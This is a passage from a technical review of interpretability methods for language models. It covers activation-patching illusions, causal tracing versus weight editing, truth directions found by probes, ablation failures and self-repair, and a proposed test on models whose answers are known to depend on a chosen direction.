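Suppose the input is 1, so the activation is (1, 0, 1), and a researcher replaces its reading along w = (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the reading from a run with input 5. The two readings differ only because of the first coordinate, but the patch splits the change between the first two coordinates. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for input 5, although the patch did not change the third coordinate, which normally carries the signal.

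Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that introduce Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model normally prefers "Mary". They trained a direction to make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much of the preference each patch removed. Figures above 100% mean the model came to prefer "John" on average.

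| Location | Patch along the direction | Same, without the part that later computation ignores | Patch of the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the feed-forward block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthens the preference for "Mary", even though the direction in that block looks important when patched alone. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem because everything earlier blocks contribute at a position passes through it, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch.

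This is more reassuring for truth directions in the residual stream than for directions among neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, each feed-forward block turns 14,336 neuron activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. A direction found by training can easily include some of these dimensions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check, which removes the part of a direction that the output ignores, can also reject a good direction. In the copying network, the third coordinate clearly carries the signal. Patching along it from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5, but removing the ignored part first gives only 1.8. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block reversed at most 4.2% of the model's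 predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

Both sides accept that a patch can change the output without showing how the model normally computes it, but they disagree about whether to call this an illusion or a fact about distributed representations. For GPT-2, patching the whole block is the more convincing check because it doesn't depend on how one divides the direction into parts.

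### Where a fact is and where an edit works

The second warning, about location, comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), whose *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared two operations on 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore the original activations at a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A layer with a large effect presumably holds information about the fact. The other operation edits the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer.

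Tracing results barely predict whether an edit will succeed. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this is because such an edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it can work through an unused route in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

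Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing results and editing success across the layers of one model, but only 0.33 in another. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that choosing components by their causal role works better than choosing them at random for removing factual knowledge, which depends mostly on feed-forward blocks.

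The same problem arises with truthfulness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on Alpaca, using probes to choose 16 attention heads. With the original steering method, these heads improved answers to TruthfulQA much more than random heads did. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to random heads often worked as well as edits to the chosen heads, and both were about as effective as training the output weights of every attention block. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that worked as well by themselves, none of which had an accurate probe.

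A trained edit can give the model a new way of answering instead of changing an existing one, so these heads may have nothing to do with truth in ordinary runs. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model represents truth. Still, the probe-selected heads remained slightly better at making the model assign higher probabilities to true answers from a fixed list, so they may have some special role.

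### What a failed removal can mean

If removing a direction doesn't change a model's answers, the answers may still depend on the information the direction was meant to capture. The researcher may have estimated the direction badly, or the model may store the same information in several places.

A moderate error in the direction can be enough to spoil the test. Suppose the model writes a signal of size 1 along a direction d and later reads it along d, while the researcher removes a direction w whose cosine with d is ρ. The reading that remains along d is

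1 − ρ²

If the removed direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction the model uses, 19% of the signal remains after removal, and at a cosine of 0.4, 84% remains. If a later layer responds only to the signal's sign, even the remaining 19% can produce the same answer as before.

Errors this large do occur. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, Open Character Training rotated the truth direction to an average cosine of 0.40 with the original. Text format also matters. When statements appeared in a chat, their Llama 3.3 70B probe, which was trained on plain statements, had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Removing the probe's direction at those earlier layers would be a poor test of whether the chat model uses a representation of truth.

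Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence of self-repair, in which normally inactive components can take over when researchers switch off another component, as the extra neuron does in the artificial model. Even changes to the weights may not be permanent. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), editing a small Qwen model to erase a fact about the Eiffel Tower raised its loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. After two more edits that erased unrelated facts, the loss fell to 4.85, so part of the erased knowledge had returned.

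If any failure can be put down to redundancy, though, no experiment could ever count against a direction. The possible explanations predict different results in further tests, which researchers could run in this order:

1. Train a new probe at the same layer after the removal. If it still works, the first direction didn't contain all the information, and the failed removal shows only that the answers don't depend on that one direction.
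2. Remove further directions until new probes fail, and compare the effect with that of removing equally many random directions. If the answers now change much more than in the control, the model was using the information and the original direction was incomplete.
3. If the answers still don't change, look for the signal in later layers and at later tokens. If it has returned, repeat the removal after every block and at every position. A change in the answers at this stage, again beyond the effect of a random control, would be evidence of self-repair.
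4. If new probes fail everywhere and the answers stay the same, the model isn't using any information that a linear probe can read. It might still use the information in a nonlinear form.

By this standard, Ghosh's result counts more against the particular truth directions the probes found than against every possible representation of truth. The signal returns in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, which makes self-repair plausible, but the paper doesn't show that hallucination stops when the signal can't return. Silencing H-neurons had little effect on factual errors, but this result is limited in the same way, because nearly all of those neurons have close substitutes.

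When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction from Gemma 2 2B, the model refused less often. Removal tests can therefore detect that a model depends on a direction, even though redundancy may sometimes hide this.

A removal test would be easier to interpret if researchers had first tried it on a model where they knew the right result. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such a check for methods that erase knowledge. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the details of made-up people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. Existing methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could be recovered. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the right location, even a simple method erased the details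 well and made them hard to recover.

Researchers could similarly train a confabulating model whose decision to answer has to pass through a chosen direction. They could then estimate that direction with a probe, as usual, and remove it. If the model still invented birthplaces, the estimate or the removal must have failed, because the researchers would already know that the answers depend on the direction.
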